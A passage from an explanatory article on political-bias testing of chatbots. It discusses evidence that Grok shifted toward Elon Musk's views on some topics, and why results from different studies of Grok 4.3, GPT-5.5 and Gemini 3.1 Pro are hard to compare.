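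Some of this is probably a real change in the model. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a test of seven chatbots with political quizzes, in which only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted.

The changes may also be limited to certain topics. On transgender rights, Grok gave the Post a purely right-wing answer that matched Elon Musk's public position. The Decoder takes this as a sign that someone deliberately adjusted the model on some topics. Moa Johansson, a researcher on the Swedish study, says in the Chalmers University of Technology press release that Grok's texts reflect more of Musk's values. Both claims are interpretations of Grok's output and don't show how xAI trained it. If they are right, Grok's score would depend heavily on how many of a test's questions concern gender or migration.

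Even the results for Grok 4.3 are hard to compare. The tests by Phan and colleagues, the Post and the Swedish researchers use different issues, answer lengths and definitions of bias, and the Swedish test also differs in language. The published figures therefore can't show how much each difference affects the results. To find out, researchers would have to present the same issues to one version of Grok as statements, mirrored requests and writing tasks, then score every answer under each definition.

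The comparison between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is also incomplete, because the replication of the Post's test did not include Gemini. When the replication left out the Post's instructions, GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers fell to 34%, so the 73-point difference between the two models' shares would almost certainly shrink under ordinary conditions. It is still unknown whether the remaining difference reflects political lean or only how readily each model mentions a second side.
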